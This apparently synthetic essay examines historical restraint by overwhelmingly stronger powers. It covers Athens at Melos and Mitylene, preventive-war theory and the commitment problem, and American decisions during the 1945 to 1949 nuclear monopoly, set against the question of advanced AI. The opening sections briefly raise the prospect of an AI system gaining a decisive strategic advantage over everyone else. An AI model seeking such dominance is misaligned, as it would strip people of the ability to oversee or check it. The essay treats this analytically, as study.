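# Historical restraint by overwhelmingly stronger powers and its lessons for advanced AI

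## What counts as restraint and how to test for it

Restraint by an overwhelmingly stronger power is the decision of a state, or any other party, not to take what it could take from a weaker one. Most of the people who study it are historians of war, occupation and empire, or political scientists who study why states fight. More recently, it has also interested people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them expect that a government, a company or eventually an AI system could gain a comparable advantage over everyone else, and they want to know what has kept the strong from using such advantages in the past.

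One old view is that nothing restrains the strong in their dealings with the weak. In the summer of 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, a small Aegean island that had stayed out of the Athenian empire. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that they could keep their land if they became a subject ally and paid tribute, or else be destroyed. The envoys refused to discuss justice, which they said applied only between sides of equal power. Otherwise, they said, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians refused the terms, endured a siege into the winter, and surrendered. The Athenians killed the adult men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island.

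The story comes from the Athenian historian Thucydides, who was in exile at the time and wrote the exchange from what he believed the two sides had argued. The exchange is therefore better evidence of how an informed Greek thought about power than of the envoys' actual words. In his account, the envoys called it a law of nature that men rule wherever they can, and told the Melians they would do the same if they were as strong.

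Restraint contradicts that law only if it is defined strictly as forgoing a gain at a weaker party's expense that the stronger party could have taken and seriously considered. Overwhelming power means enough strength to impose an outcome on another party and bear the losses and expense of doing so. It does not require invincibility. Athens, for example, had to besiege Melos but had the resources to do it.

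The test needs to be strict because a power that is idle or busy can look merciful. Around 425 BC Athens demanded tribute from Melos, and the Melians refused to pay. Athens did not enforce the demand for about eight years because its forces were fully engaged against Sparta. When a truce freed them, Athens sent a fleet to Melos.

### Four questions

Four questions help to tell restraint from its look-alikes:

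- Could the stronger party have done worse to the weaker one?
- Would it have gained by doing so?
- Did anyone with influence seriously propose the harsher course?
- Who or what stopped it?

Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, propose a similar test of ability. They advise scholars who study why something happens to compare it only with cases where it could have happened but did not. A country that cannot reach its neighbour's capital provides no evidence about why countries spare their neighbours. Asking whether the stronger party stood to gain also excludes cases where it left alone something it did not want.

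If we count restraint only where someone made a real proposal for the harsher course, we will miss some cases where nobody raised the idea because everybody found it unthinkable. Those may be the deepest cases of restraint, but they leave little trace in any archive. The requirement leaves us with cases where there is something to examine.

Athens's treatment of Mitylene is a good trial of all four. Mitylene, a city on the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 427 BC and lost. In *The Mitylenian Debate*, Thucydides says that the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a galley with the order to Paches, the general there. By the next day many citizens regretted the cruelty of the decree, and the authorities called a second assembly. Cleon, who had carried the original motion, argued that the empire was a despotism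 over unwilling subjects and that only a terrible example would prevent the next revolt. Diodotus opposed him and narrowly won the show of hands. A second galley left with the reversal about a day and a night behind the first. Its crew ate at the oars and slept in turns, and they arrived just after Paches had read the decree, before he had carried it out.

Athens could plainly have done worse, since Paches held the city and the assembly had already voted for the harsher course. It is harder to say whether Athens would have gained from it, and Cleon and Diodotus disagreed about this. Cleon promised that it would deter other revolts. Diodotus answered that rebels who expect death whether they surrender early or late will hold out to the end, so Athens would pay for longer sieges and win ruined towns that yielded no revenue. He also said that the common people in the subject cities were friendly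 to Athens, and that a massacre would drive them over to its enemies.

It is also hard to tell what stopped the killing. Citizens wanted a second vote out of remorse, and the Mitylenian ambassadors and their Athenian supporters pressed the authorities to hold one. Diodotus then won it by telling the audience to set pity aside and think of the empire's income. With a margin that thin, any of these may have been indispensable. We also can't tell from the speech what moved his listeners or Diodotus himself, since a speaker who pitied the condemned would have good reason to talk about money to a crowd afraid of looking soft.

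The mercy was also partial. According to Thucydides, the Athenians executed more than a thousand men as ringleaders, pulled down the city's walls, seized its ships and divided most of the island's land into 3,000 allotments. They reserved 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenian shareholders, and the Lesbians went on farming the land and paid the shareholders rent. The claim that Athens spared Mitylene is true compared with the first decree, but by hardly any other standard. Most claims of restraint likewise need a stated alternative before anyone can judge them.

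### Rival explanations

When a strong party holds back, there are at least six possible explanations. It may have been unable to go further. It may have been able to, but unwilling to spend the money, effort or lives required. It may have wanted the weaker party alive and productive, like a ruler who expects to tax the same subjects for years. This stake in the weaker party's future output is called an encompassing interest. Outsiders such as allies, creditors or rival powers may have threatened it. Its own institutions (a legislature, a court, a rule that permits a second vote) may have stopped it. Or the people in charge may have believed that the harsher course was wrong.

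The Melians tried most of these on the Athenians. They argued that everyone benefits from being able to appeal to fairness, including Athens, which might one day fall. They warned that an attack on a neutral would turn other neutrals into enemies, and they counted on Sparta to send help. The Athenian envoys replied that they feared discontented subjects more than distant neutrals, that those subjects would take Melian independence as a sign of Athenian weakness, and that the Spartans would not cross a sea that Athens controlled. They did concede that they would gain more by sparing Melos than by destroying it, but only if it submitted.

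The explanations predict different things, and that gives a way to separate them.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Commanders at the time judged that the harsher course would fail | The same power did as much elsewhere, with forces to spare |
| Cost | Leaders named a price in lives, money or time, and changed their minds as it changed | They held back even when the price was low |
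| Interest in the weaker party's survival | The stronger party drew taxes, rent, trade or military help that it would have lost | Clearing the land and resettling it would have paid better |
| Third-party pressure | An outsider threatened a real cost, and the decision followed the threat | The decision came first, or the outsider had no hold |
| Domestic institutions | Leaders wanted to go further and a vote, court or law prevented them | Leaders with a free hand made the same choice |
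| Moral belief | Decision-makers held to the belief in private, and when it cost them something | Moral language appeared only in public, or only afterwards |

Private records made before the outcome was known are better evidence than memoirs, and a change in one condition while the others stay the same is better evidence than either. Pairs of similar cases can approximate such a change. For example, Athens dealt with Mitylene and Melos as an imperial power eleven years apart. The Athenians collected rent from people who stayed on the land on Lesbos, whereas on Melos they took the replacement value, meaning what a stronger party gains by removing the weaker one and using its land directly. That contrast is consistent with self-interest. But Mitylene also had friends in Athens and got a second hearing, and by 416 BC years of war had made the Athenians harsher in general. The role of institutions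 is also unclear, because historians do not know whether the assembly or the generals on the island decided the fate of the Melians.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

Restraint is most surprising in a power that is ahead and expects to lose its lead. Such a power has a motive for preventive war, which means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not attacking or about to attack. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy sums up this reasoning as "better now than later". He distinguishes it from pre-emption, where a state strikes because it expects an attack at any moment. A state that pre-empts would rather not fight at all, while one that starts a preventive war wants to fight soon because it expects worse odds or worse terms if it waits.

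Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so when power shifts between two states, there ought to be some settlement that both would prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traces their failure to settle to a commitment problem, the difficulty of making others believe a promise that one will later have the power and a motive to break. A rising state can promise to keep treating its rival well, but both states know that it will be able to demand more once it is stronger and that no authority stands above them to enforce the promise. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. War can result without either side misjudging the other or being unusually greedy.

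Suppose two people own a shop together, and next year one of them will inherit enough shares to control it. She promises to keep splitting the profits equally, and she means it, but no contract can bind her once she has the votes. Her partner can force a sale today, at a loss to both. An equal split for the rest of their lives would be better for both of them, but he may well force the sale because she cannot make her promise credible.

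The commitment problem is worse when the shift in power is larger and faster. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the side about to grow stronger must offer the currently stronger side enough to keep it from fighting. It can hand over at most everything now in dispute, and anything more must be promised for later. Those promises are believable only up to the point where the rising side would gain by breaking them. Believable offers are enough if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting, no believable offer is large enough, and the currently stronger side does better to use its power while it has it. Powell also argues that war can start for a separate reason, which is that maintaining forces to deter a rival forever may cost more than one attempt to eliminate the threat.

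A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Levy can think of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself, and he points to declining powers that let a rival rise, among them Britain as the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. The absence of a preventive war is therefore weak evidence of restraint without evidence that leaders considered an attack and could have carried it out.

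Even then, the reasons may be hard to separate. Levy cites Scott Silverstone's account of why Britain and France did not respond with force when German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936. Silverstone argues that their leaders feared even a successful preventive war would divide opinion at home and leave behind an unstable order that others saw as illegitimate. Moral belief seems to act indirectly here, since a leader with no scruples may still hold back because voters and foreign governments have them. Levy thinks the argument needs more testing. He also notes that elected leaders may hold back out of self-interest, because they would face the consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors.

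The commitment problem also affects a strong party that sincerely intends to be lenient. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, and Fearon says one main reason was that they did not trust him to stop there. He judges that both sides wished to avoid the war that followed. A stronger party may gain nothing from good intentions that nobody can verify. One remedy is self-binding, which means deliberately accepting rules or arrangements that make one's own power harder to abuse. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry built a theory of the Western order after 1945 on this idea.

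Both sides of the problem apply to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues that commitment problems, more than hidden information, create a significant risk of war then. If one party gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep doing so, the others would have to rely on its restraint with no way to enforce it.

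### Why failures belong in the comparison

A list of only the powers that held back cannot show how common restraint is, and it can easily mislead about the causes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from economics. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast under governments that tightly controlled labour, and many concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The link disappeared, as slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones.

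Choosing cases by region was no safer. Among East Asian countries alone, repression and growth did rise together, but growth there averaged 5.2 per cent a year, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing East Asia in effect meant selecting countries that had grown quickly.

Studying only merciful powers risks the same mistake. Even if all of them had an elected legislature or a popular assembly, that would prove little until someone checked whether merciless powers had one too. Athens had its assembly both in 427 BC, when it spared most of the people of Mytilene, and in 416, when it destroyed Melos. One case like Melos is enough to show that a condition does not guarantee restraint, and one restrained power that lacked the condition is enough to show that it isn't necessary. A small, hand-picked set of cases can support conclusions of that kind, but it cannot yield a rate, such as the share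 of overwhelmingly strong powers that hold back.

Survivorship bias is another distortion, and it is harder to correct. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, warn that even data sets covering every existing country can mislead when the thing under study affects which countries survive to be counted. This problem is serious for studies of restraint because the worst failures eliminate the weaker party. Melos is famous because Thucydides wrote about it, but many smaller communities that stronger neighbours wiped out had no chronicler, so any tally drawn from written history probably counts too few of them.

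## The American nuclear monopoly and the case against preventive war, 1945 to 1950

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Unlike most cases of this kind, this period left a large stock of secret papers written before anyone knew how things would turn out. American leaders expected the monopoly to end and feared what would follow, yet they let it end without a war. They had a strong motive to attack, by the "better now than later" reasoning that Levy describes. Whether they deserve credit for restraint depends partly on what an attack could have achieved.

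### Bombs, bombers and the Soviet army

Most Americans, including most officials, did not know how many atomic bombs their country had. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, asked whether it had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The country had 170 that year. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) recounts that the Energy Department kept the early counts secret until 1993.

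The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, compiled by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

| Year | American weapons | Combined yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
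| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |

Some other tallies are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 32 weapons for 1947 and 110 for 1948. On either count, the force was small compared with what the Air Force thought it needed. In the summer of 1947, its planners picked 49 vital targets, calculated that these would require 100 explosions, and doubled that number to 200 to allow for bombers lost on the way.

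Delivery was a further problem. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 B-29 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and each could carry just one. The bombs were stored as parts, and early in 1948 the armed forces had two teams to assemble them. Each team needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb, and a finished bomb stayed usable only briefly. General George Kenney, who commanded the bomber force, warned that it would take up to five days to get the first loaded aircraft off the ground and up to 30 days to mount an attack by a full bomber group. Planners thought they might drop 30 bombs in the first month of a war. Most of the bombers would also have to fly from foreign bases, chiefly British ones, and as late as 1950 the United States had no firm agreement with Britain on using them, which gave Britain something close to a veto over an attack.

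The Soviet Union had the advantage on the ground. Western intelligence estimated that its army had about 175 divisions. Later research showed that many of these were skeleton units, but American leaders based their decisions on the original estimate. The United States Army had ten divisions in June 1950, all below strength. Few people in Washington thought anything could stop a Soviet advance to the English Channel. Each side therefore had a way to deter the other, the United States by threatening Soviet cities with its bombers and the Soviet Union by threatening Western Europe with its army.

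The United States' inability to fight a preventive war in 1948 is partly evidence that its leaders had not wanted one in 1946. It had by far the world's largest economy, and its military weakness was partly its own choice. It demobilized quickly after 1945, cut parts of the atomic programme out of early budgets, and kept the bomb so secret that few airmen learned to handle one. A government that intended to fight a preventive war would have trained the assembly teams and modified the bombers first. However, no decision could have quickly ended the shortage of fissile material, and nobody seems to have kept the force small as a safeguard against the temptation to use it.

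### What the planners expected from an attack

In October 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) examined the opening phase of the then-current war plan, in which bombers would attack 70 target areas over about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs.

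First they estimated industrial damage and casualties from target maps and the available intelligence on factories and stockpiles. They then judged how the Soviet government, people and soldiers would react, using psychological studies and interviews with people who knew the country. Finally they worked out how the damage and reactions together would affect Soviet military operations. They were instructed to assume that every bomb reached its target, and they also assumed an average accuracy of about 3,000 feet.

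Even on these generous terms, the predicted results were discouraging. The attack would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, with oil refining hit hardest. It could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the 70 cities and injure another 4 million. It would not bring about surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's control of the country. Most Soviet citizens would take the bombing as proof that their government's propaganda had been right, and would fight harder. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would slow it later. The forecast that the Soviet Union would not surrender was reasonable, since it had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany and had fought on.

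The committee still called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending" and wanted every reasonable effort made to prepare for it. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions but noted that damage on that scale in so short a time should slow recovery, and that the psychological findings were informed opinions on a matter nobody could settle. The six officers also came from services that were fighting over money, which gave the Navy good reason to doubt the Air Force's bombing plans and the Air Force good reason to defend them. Because both services signed the report, it probably reflects what neither could dispute, along with some compromise.

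Harmon's committee worked from a war plan in which the Soviet Union started the war, so it never examined an American surprise attack. Surprise would have helped the bombers get through, but the committee had already assumed that all of them would, so surprise could not have raised the damage much above its estimates. Surprise might also have caught the Soviet army unready to march, but it was unlikely to be achieved because the bombs took time to assemble and had to be moved to Britain.

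In February 1950, a second group of analysts reported on the bombers' chances of delivering their weapons. They found that expected bomber losses and supply shortages ruled out the full planned offensive, which included conventional bombing. They judged the atomic part feasible if the Air Force secured its overseas bases and fuel, and if Soviet air defences were no better than the analysts assumed.

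These findings came late. In April 1949, after an Air Force briefing, President Harry Truman was still asking whether the bombers would reach their targets and what they would achieve if they did. Anyone who explains American conduct by military weakness has to account for the fact that Truman, who would have made the decision, did not have this analysis for most of the monopoly. He knew that the stockpile was small, but otherwise he had the assurances of airmen who were confident of success.

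### Custody, Berlin and NSC 30

Truman kept the bombs out of military hands. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear material, and the president could order it to transfer weapons to the armed forces when he thought it necessary. The services wanted permanent possession. On 21 July 1948, four weeks after Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin, Defense Secretary Forrestal went to the White House to ask for it. According to *Meeting at the White House* (1948), his main reason was that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should also have custody of it.

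*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025), a history of Truman and the bomb, describes the meeting largely from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, compared the bomb to a product that improves after salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman replied that the country should not use it unless it absolutely had to. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said, since it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, objected that 98 percent of the atomic energy budget went to weapons, which made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had turned the request down.

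Lilienthal wanted that answer and may have written down the remarks that pleased him most. Forrestal, who wanted the opposite answer, took notes on a talk with Truman six days before the meeting. They confirm that the president meant to decide for himself and did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to do it for him, but they are weaker evidence of how he felt. The refusal itself is fairly strong evidence of moral belief, because it made the bombs slower to use in a crisis and went against the unanimous advice of his military chiefs.

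During the blockade, General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, proposed forcing an armed convoy through to the city. Truman chose to supply it by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, which looked like a nuclear threat, but these B-29s could not carry atomic bombs, and the bombs stayed in the United States. The airlift worked, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, so Truman never had to decide what to do if it failed. He had told military leaders in September 1948 that he prayed he would never have to order the use of atomic bombs, but that nobody should doubt he would if it became necessary.

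The refusal of custody and the airlift did not settle how the United States meant to use the bomb. Royall had complained in May 1948 that the services were planning on the assumption that they would use it, while some people in the government questioned this on moral grounds. The National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, answered him in September with a paper, NSC 30. It told the military to be ready to use atomic weapons but advised against deciding in advance whether or when to do so, leaving that decision to the president at the time. The reasons it gave were mostly about how other people would react. If Soviet officials suspected that Washington might hold back, they might attack, and Western Europeans would lose what little sense of security they had. A public discussion would also put a moral question to Americans before they understood what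 was at stake.

George Allen, the State Department official responsible for public opinion, agreed with the paper and took its logic further. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that voters might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because they would refuse to accept American deaths that a shorter war could have prevented. He was guessing, but judging public opinion was his job, and his memorandum is some evidence against the view that a public taboo already protected the Soviet Union in 1948.

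### Calls for preventive war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known civilian who wanted to exploit the monopoly. From 1945 to 1948 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons and threaten war if it refused. The United States had offered a plan for such control in 1946, without the threat. Russell expected Stalin to give way, but he accepted that the West might have to carry out the threat. In a private letter of May 1948 he predicted that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe in such a war and do damage that no reconquest could repair, but he still thought the war worth fighting. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in 1959.

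Russell made a serious argument for threatening the Soviet Union with war, even though he expected, as American planners did, that such a war would mean the loss of Europe. He feared that a far worse war would follow once both sides had the bomb.

Gentile, a military historian, finds that the idea of preventive war also became widespread in the American military after 1945, but that its supporters were often cryptic because Americans held a strong ideal of never striking first. In late 1945 a board of Air Force generals wrote that the country must be ready for "retaliatory or preventive action". After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, General Curtis LeMay thought the lesson might be to redefine what counted as an aggressive act, so that the United States could strike before a second and greater Pearl Harbor. It is hard to tell from such phrases whether the writer meant preventive war or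 pre-emption, and some of the vagueness was probably deliberate.

Two men spoke more bluntly after the Korean War began in June 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb. In a speech in Boston that August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that if he had the order he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic bomb sites in a week. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, and Truman later made him ambassador to Ireland. The Air Force suspended Anderson, who soon retired. On 1 September Truman said in a radio address that Americans did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war" and called such wars a weapon of dictators.

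These punishments show what officials could not say in public, but they are weaker evidence of what the government thought. In September 1950 the United States was fighting in Korea under a United Nations flag and needed its allies' support. It also had good reason not to let the Soviet Union think an attack was coming. We need a document that was not meant for publication to see what the government thought.

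### The answer in NSC 68

After the Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered a review of the country's aims and strategy. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, led the drafting of the resulting National Security Council paper, which was complete by April 1950. *NSC 68* (1950) compared four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid military and economic build-up. Nitze's team recommended the build-up.

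The National Security Council's *NSC 68* set out the motive for preventive war plainly. It predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would be able to do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack. Its chapter on atomic weapons warned that two large arsenals might be "an incitement to war" rather than a deterrent, because whoever struck first could gain so much. Powell's model of the commitment problem predicts war under roughly these conditions.

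Some supporters of preventive war argued that free countries might never mobilize without the shock of a war. NSC 68 conceded that this argument was powerful "in the light of history", but gave four kinds of reasons against starting a war.

The United States could strike only with atomic weapons, and the drafters estimated that this alone would not make Moscow surrender. The Harmon committee reasoned the same way. A larger arsenal might change that conclusion. The drafters had a motive to stress American weakness, since their case for rearmament depended on it, but the military studies of 1949 and early 1950 agree with them.

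**Europe would be lost.** The Soviet army would occupy most or all of Eurasia, and a long struggle would destroy Western Europe's free institutions and cripple its ability to recover. This would have mattered less to a power that cared only about its own safety. The Americans cared about Western Europe both for its own sake and because its industry would threaten them in Soviet hands, and the paper does not separate the two reasons. Western Europe would need an army that could hold back the Soviet one, because larger bomber forces alone would not remove the problem.

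NSC-68 predicts that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who might support the war once it had begun but would find the responsibility "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just. Most of this predicts how others would feel, so a planner with no scruples could have written it. It resembles the indirect effect of morality that Silverstone found in Britain and France in 1936. Elsewhere, though, NSC-68 makes a moral argument of its own. It calls force a last resort for a free society, justified only when the need is "clear and compelling" and the great majority of its people agree.

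**Victory would leave disorder.** After a preventive war, the United States would struggle to build an international order that others accepted, and a similar regime might return in Russia. Military victory would not end the conflict of ideas. More bombs would not solve these problems, and a larger attack would probably make them worse.

NSC 68, completed in April 1950, gives the military reasons against a preventive attack first, then turns to morality and the postwar order with the words "apart from this, however". It says that these last considerations are no less weighty for being imponderable, and that they rule out an attack unless a Soviet blow is already on its way. Taken literally, this means the moral and political reasons would have been enough on their own. But it is easier to reject an attack on principle after explaining that it would fail. The drafters did not have to choose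 between conscience and a likely victory, so the document can't show how much the moral reasons counted by themselves.

A different passage is better evidence of restraint. In explaining why negotiations were unlikely to succeed, the National Security Council paper said that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement on Moscow. It listed this among the realities of the time and gave no reason. Threatening war would have been far easier than fighting one, and Russell had recommended such a threat. Washington relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack but did not use it to issue an ultimatum. The leaders may have thought that Stalin would call the bluff, given the limits of what an atomic attack could achieve, and in that case this too was mainly prudence. But a government bent on exploiting its advantage would probably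 have tried a threat anyway.

### Weakness, strategy or norms

Historians and political scientists disagree about which of these reasons explain American restraint. The political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), treats the failure to exploit the American lead as a puzzle and considers possible answers, from the small stockpile to moral inhibition. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an essay on American strategy, argues more broadly that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain American leaders' choices about the bomb.

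In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) gives a mainly strategic explanation for why states without nuclear weapons so often defy states that have them. He counts sixteen wars between such pairs from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. He argues that using nuclear weapons has drawbacks even for a state with a monopoly. It can destroy what the two sides are fighting over, harm friendly countries, turn neutrals into enemies, widen the war and encourage others to build bombs of their own. The weaker side can keep these drawbacks greater than the benefits by not threatening anything vital to the nuclear state. A non-nuclear state with strong conventional forces has to be especially careful, because it frightens its opponent more.

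Berlin fits this account well. Stalin cut off a city that the Western powers cared about, but he did not seize it or shoot down the transport planes. This left the Americans with a less harmful response than atomic war, an airlift, and they took it. The account works less well for preventive war, where the stronger side chooses the moment and there is no particular provocation for the weaker side to avoid. But several of the drawbacks on Avey's list still apply there, above all the harm to friends.

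Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) gives norms a larger role. It describes a prohibition on using nuclear weapons that developed after 1945 and was still weak under Truman. Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* traces the prohibition's beginnings to Truman. According to Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb*, Wellerstein argues that Truman centralized authority over the weapons in his own office to make sure nobody used them again. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds the book persuasive overall but its coverage of 1945 to 1950 thinner than the rest. He also faults Truman for supporting further tests and authorizing the hydrogen bomb.

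The papers of 1948 to 1950 give little support to a general norm against nuclear use in wartime. The Harmon committee wanted atomic weapons used early in a war. NSC 30 described it as futile to hope for limits on particular weapons once a war had started. Nitze's team considered a promise never to use atomic weapons first and rejected it, because the United States was too weak in conventional forces and its allies would think it had abandoned them. Truman felt real revulsion at using the bomb, but this was one man's feeling, and he also said he would give the order if he had to.

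The norm against starting a war seems to have been stronger in these years than the norm against using the bomb, and it was much more widely shared. It led officers to speak cryptically and ended Anderson's career, and a top-secret paper took for granted that Americans would not accept a preventive attack. The two norms are easy to confuse because both counted against a preventive nuclear attack.

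Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg has done the most to challenge the reassuring account of American restraint. The review forum H-Diplo/ISSF summarizes his view as being that preventive war had a much stronger pull during the Cold War than many scholars have thought. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) follows American thinking from 1949 to 1954 and ties it closely to the military balance. He argues that early in this period, officials felt too weak for a showdown and wanted to delay one until rearmament had taken effect. If he is right, some of what looks like restraint in 1950 was officials waiting until the United States was stronger.

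### After August 1949

The Soviet test can be used to check these explanations because it ended the monopoly without ending American superiority. The United States had about 60 atomic weapons for each Soviet one in 1950 and about 17 in 1952. The drafters estimated that the Soviet Union would not be able to do serious damage to American cities until about 1954. If the shortage of bombs had been the main reason Washington held back, the temptation to attack should have grown as the shortage eased, especially since officials could now see that little time was left. In July 1949 American intelligence had still thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, so few officials had felt much hurry during the monopoly.

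Talk of preventive war grew louder, as Matthews and Anderson showed, but policy did not follow. This counts against the simplest version of the weakness argument. It counts less against the version based on Europe's vulnerability, since Western Europe still had no army that could stop the Soviet one, and even a handful of Soviet bombs put London and the British airfields at risk. The Air Force was also slow to turn bombs into usable strength. Late in 1950 its planners still expected the atomic part of their offensive to take about three months.

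By 1953 the American stockpile had passed a thousand weapons, the Western allies had begun to rearm, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear devices. That September President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race went on indefinitely, Americans might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. The president himself was now raising the question, when the United States was stronger than it had been at any point during its monopoly. Within about a year and a half, Eisenhower had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

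Soviet retaliation was by then a serious worry, so the refusal is not clear evidence of conscience either. But one of Eisenhower's objections had nothing to do with the risk of losing. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. Athens had 500 colonists ready to settle Melos, but the United States had no use for Soviet land. Destroying the Soviet state would only have removed a danger, and the United States would then have had to govern the ruined territory or leave it to others.

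## The American offer to put atomic energy under international control, 1946

While some officers wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ran out, the United States government proposed to give it up. In June 1946 it offered to hand its atomic plants to an international authority and eventually dispose of its bombs, if every other country agreed not to build any. As written, the offer was a major act of self-restraint, but the order in which countries would have to make concessions was a problem.

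### Why give up a monopoly

The case for the offer rested on a forecast that the American monopoly on the bomb would be short. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They argued that trying to keep the bomb secret in peacetime would be futile (summarized in Wellerstein, 2012) and predicted that other countries might have bombs within ten years (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report*, 2017). They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and to seek an agreement on international control at once. They warned that delay would give "a flying start" to an unlimited arms race (quoted in Michael, 2011). If the race was inevitable, they added,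 the United States should put off the start and lengthen its lead.

Stimson did not take their advice about using the bomb, but within three months he too was urging international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how his views changed. In July 1945 he still wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize its government before the United States cooperated with it. By September he had dropped that condition and proposed a simple covenant. The Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. The proposal included no safeguards. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Stimson found it easier to make such an idealistic proposal because he was about to retire.

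American officials disagreed about how long the country's atomic monopoly would last. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had told Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty, partly because he was secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade uranium. In early 1946 President Truman believed Groves. A government gives up far less by trading away a monopoly it expects to lose in four years than one it expects to keep for twenty.

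### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led a committee to prepare the American position, with technical advice from a board under David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator. Its leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, published in March, is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, gives a close account of it.

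Lilienthal's board thought inspection alone would fail. Fuel for a power station and material for a bomb come from the same mines and pass through many of the same processes, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The board proposed barring nations from the dangerous steps. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium and thorium and run the plants that turned them into bomb material. A country that built such a plant for itself would be in violation, whatever the plant was for.

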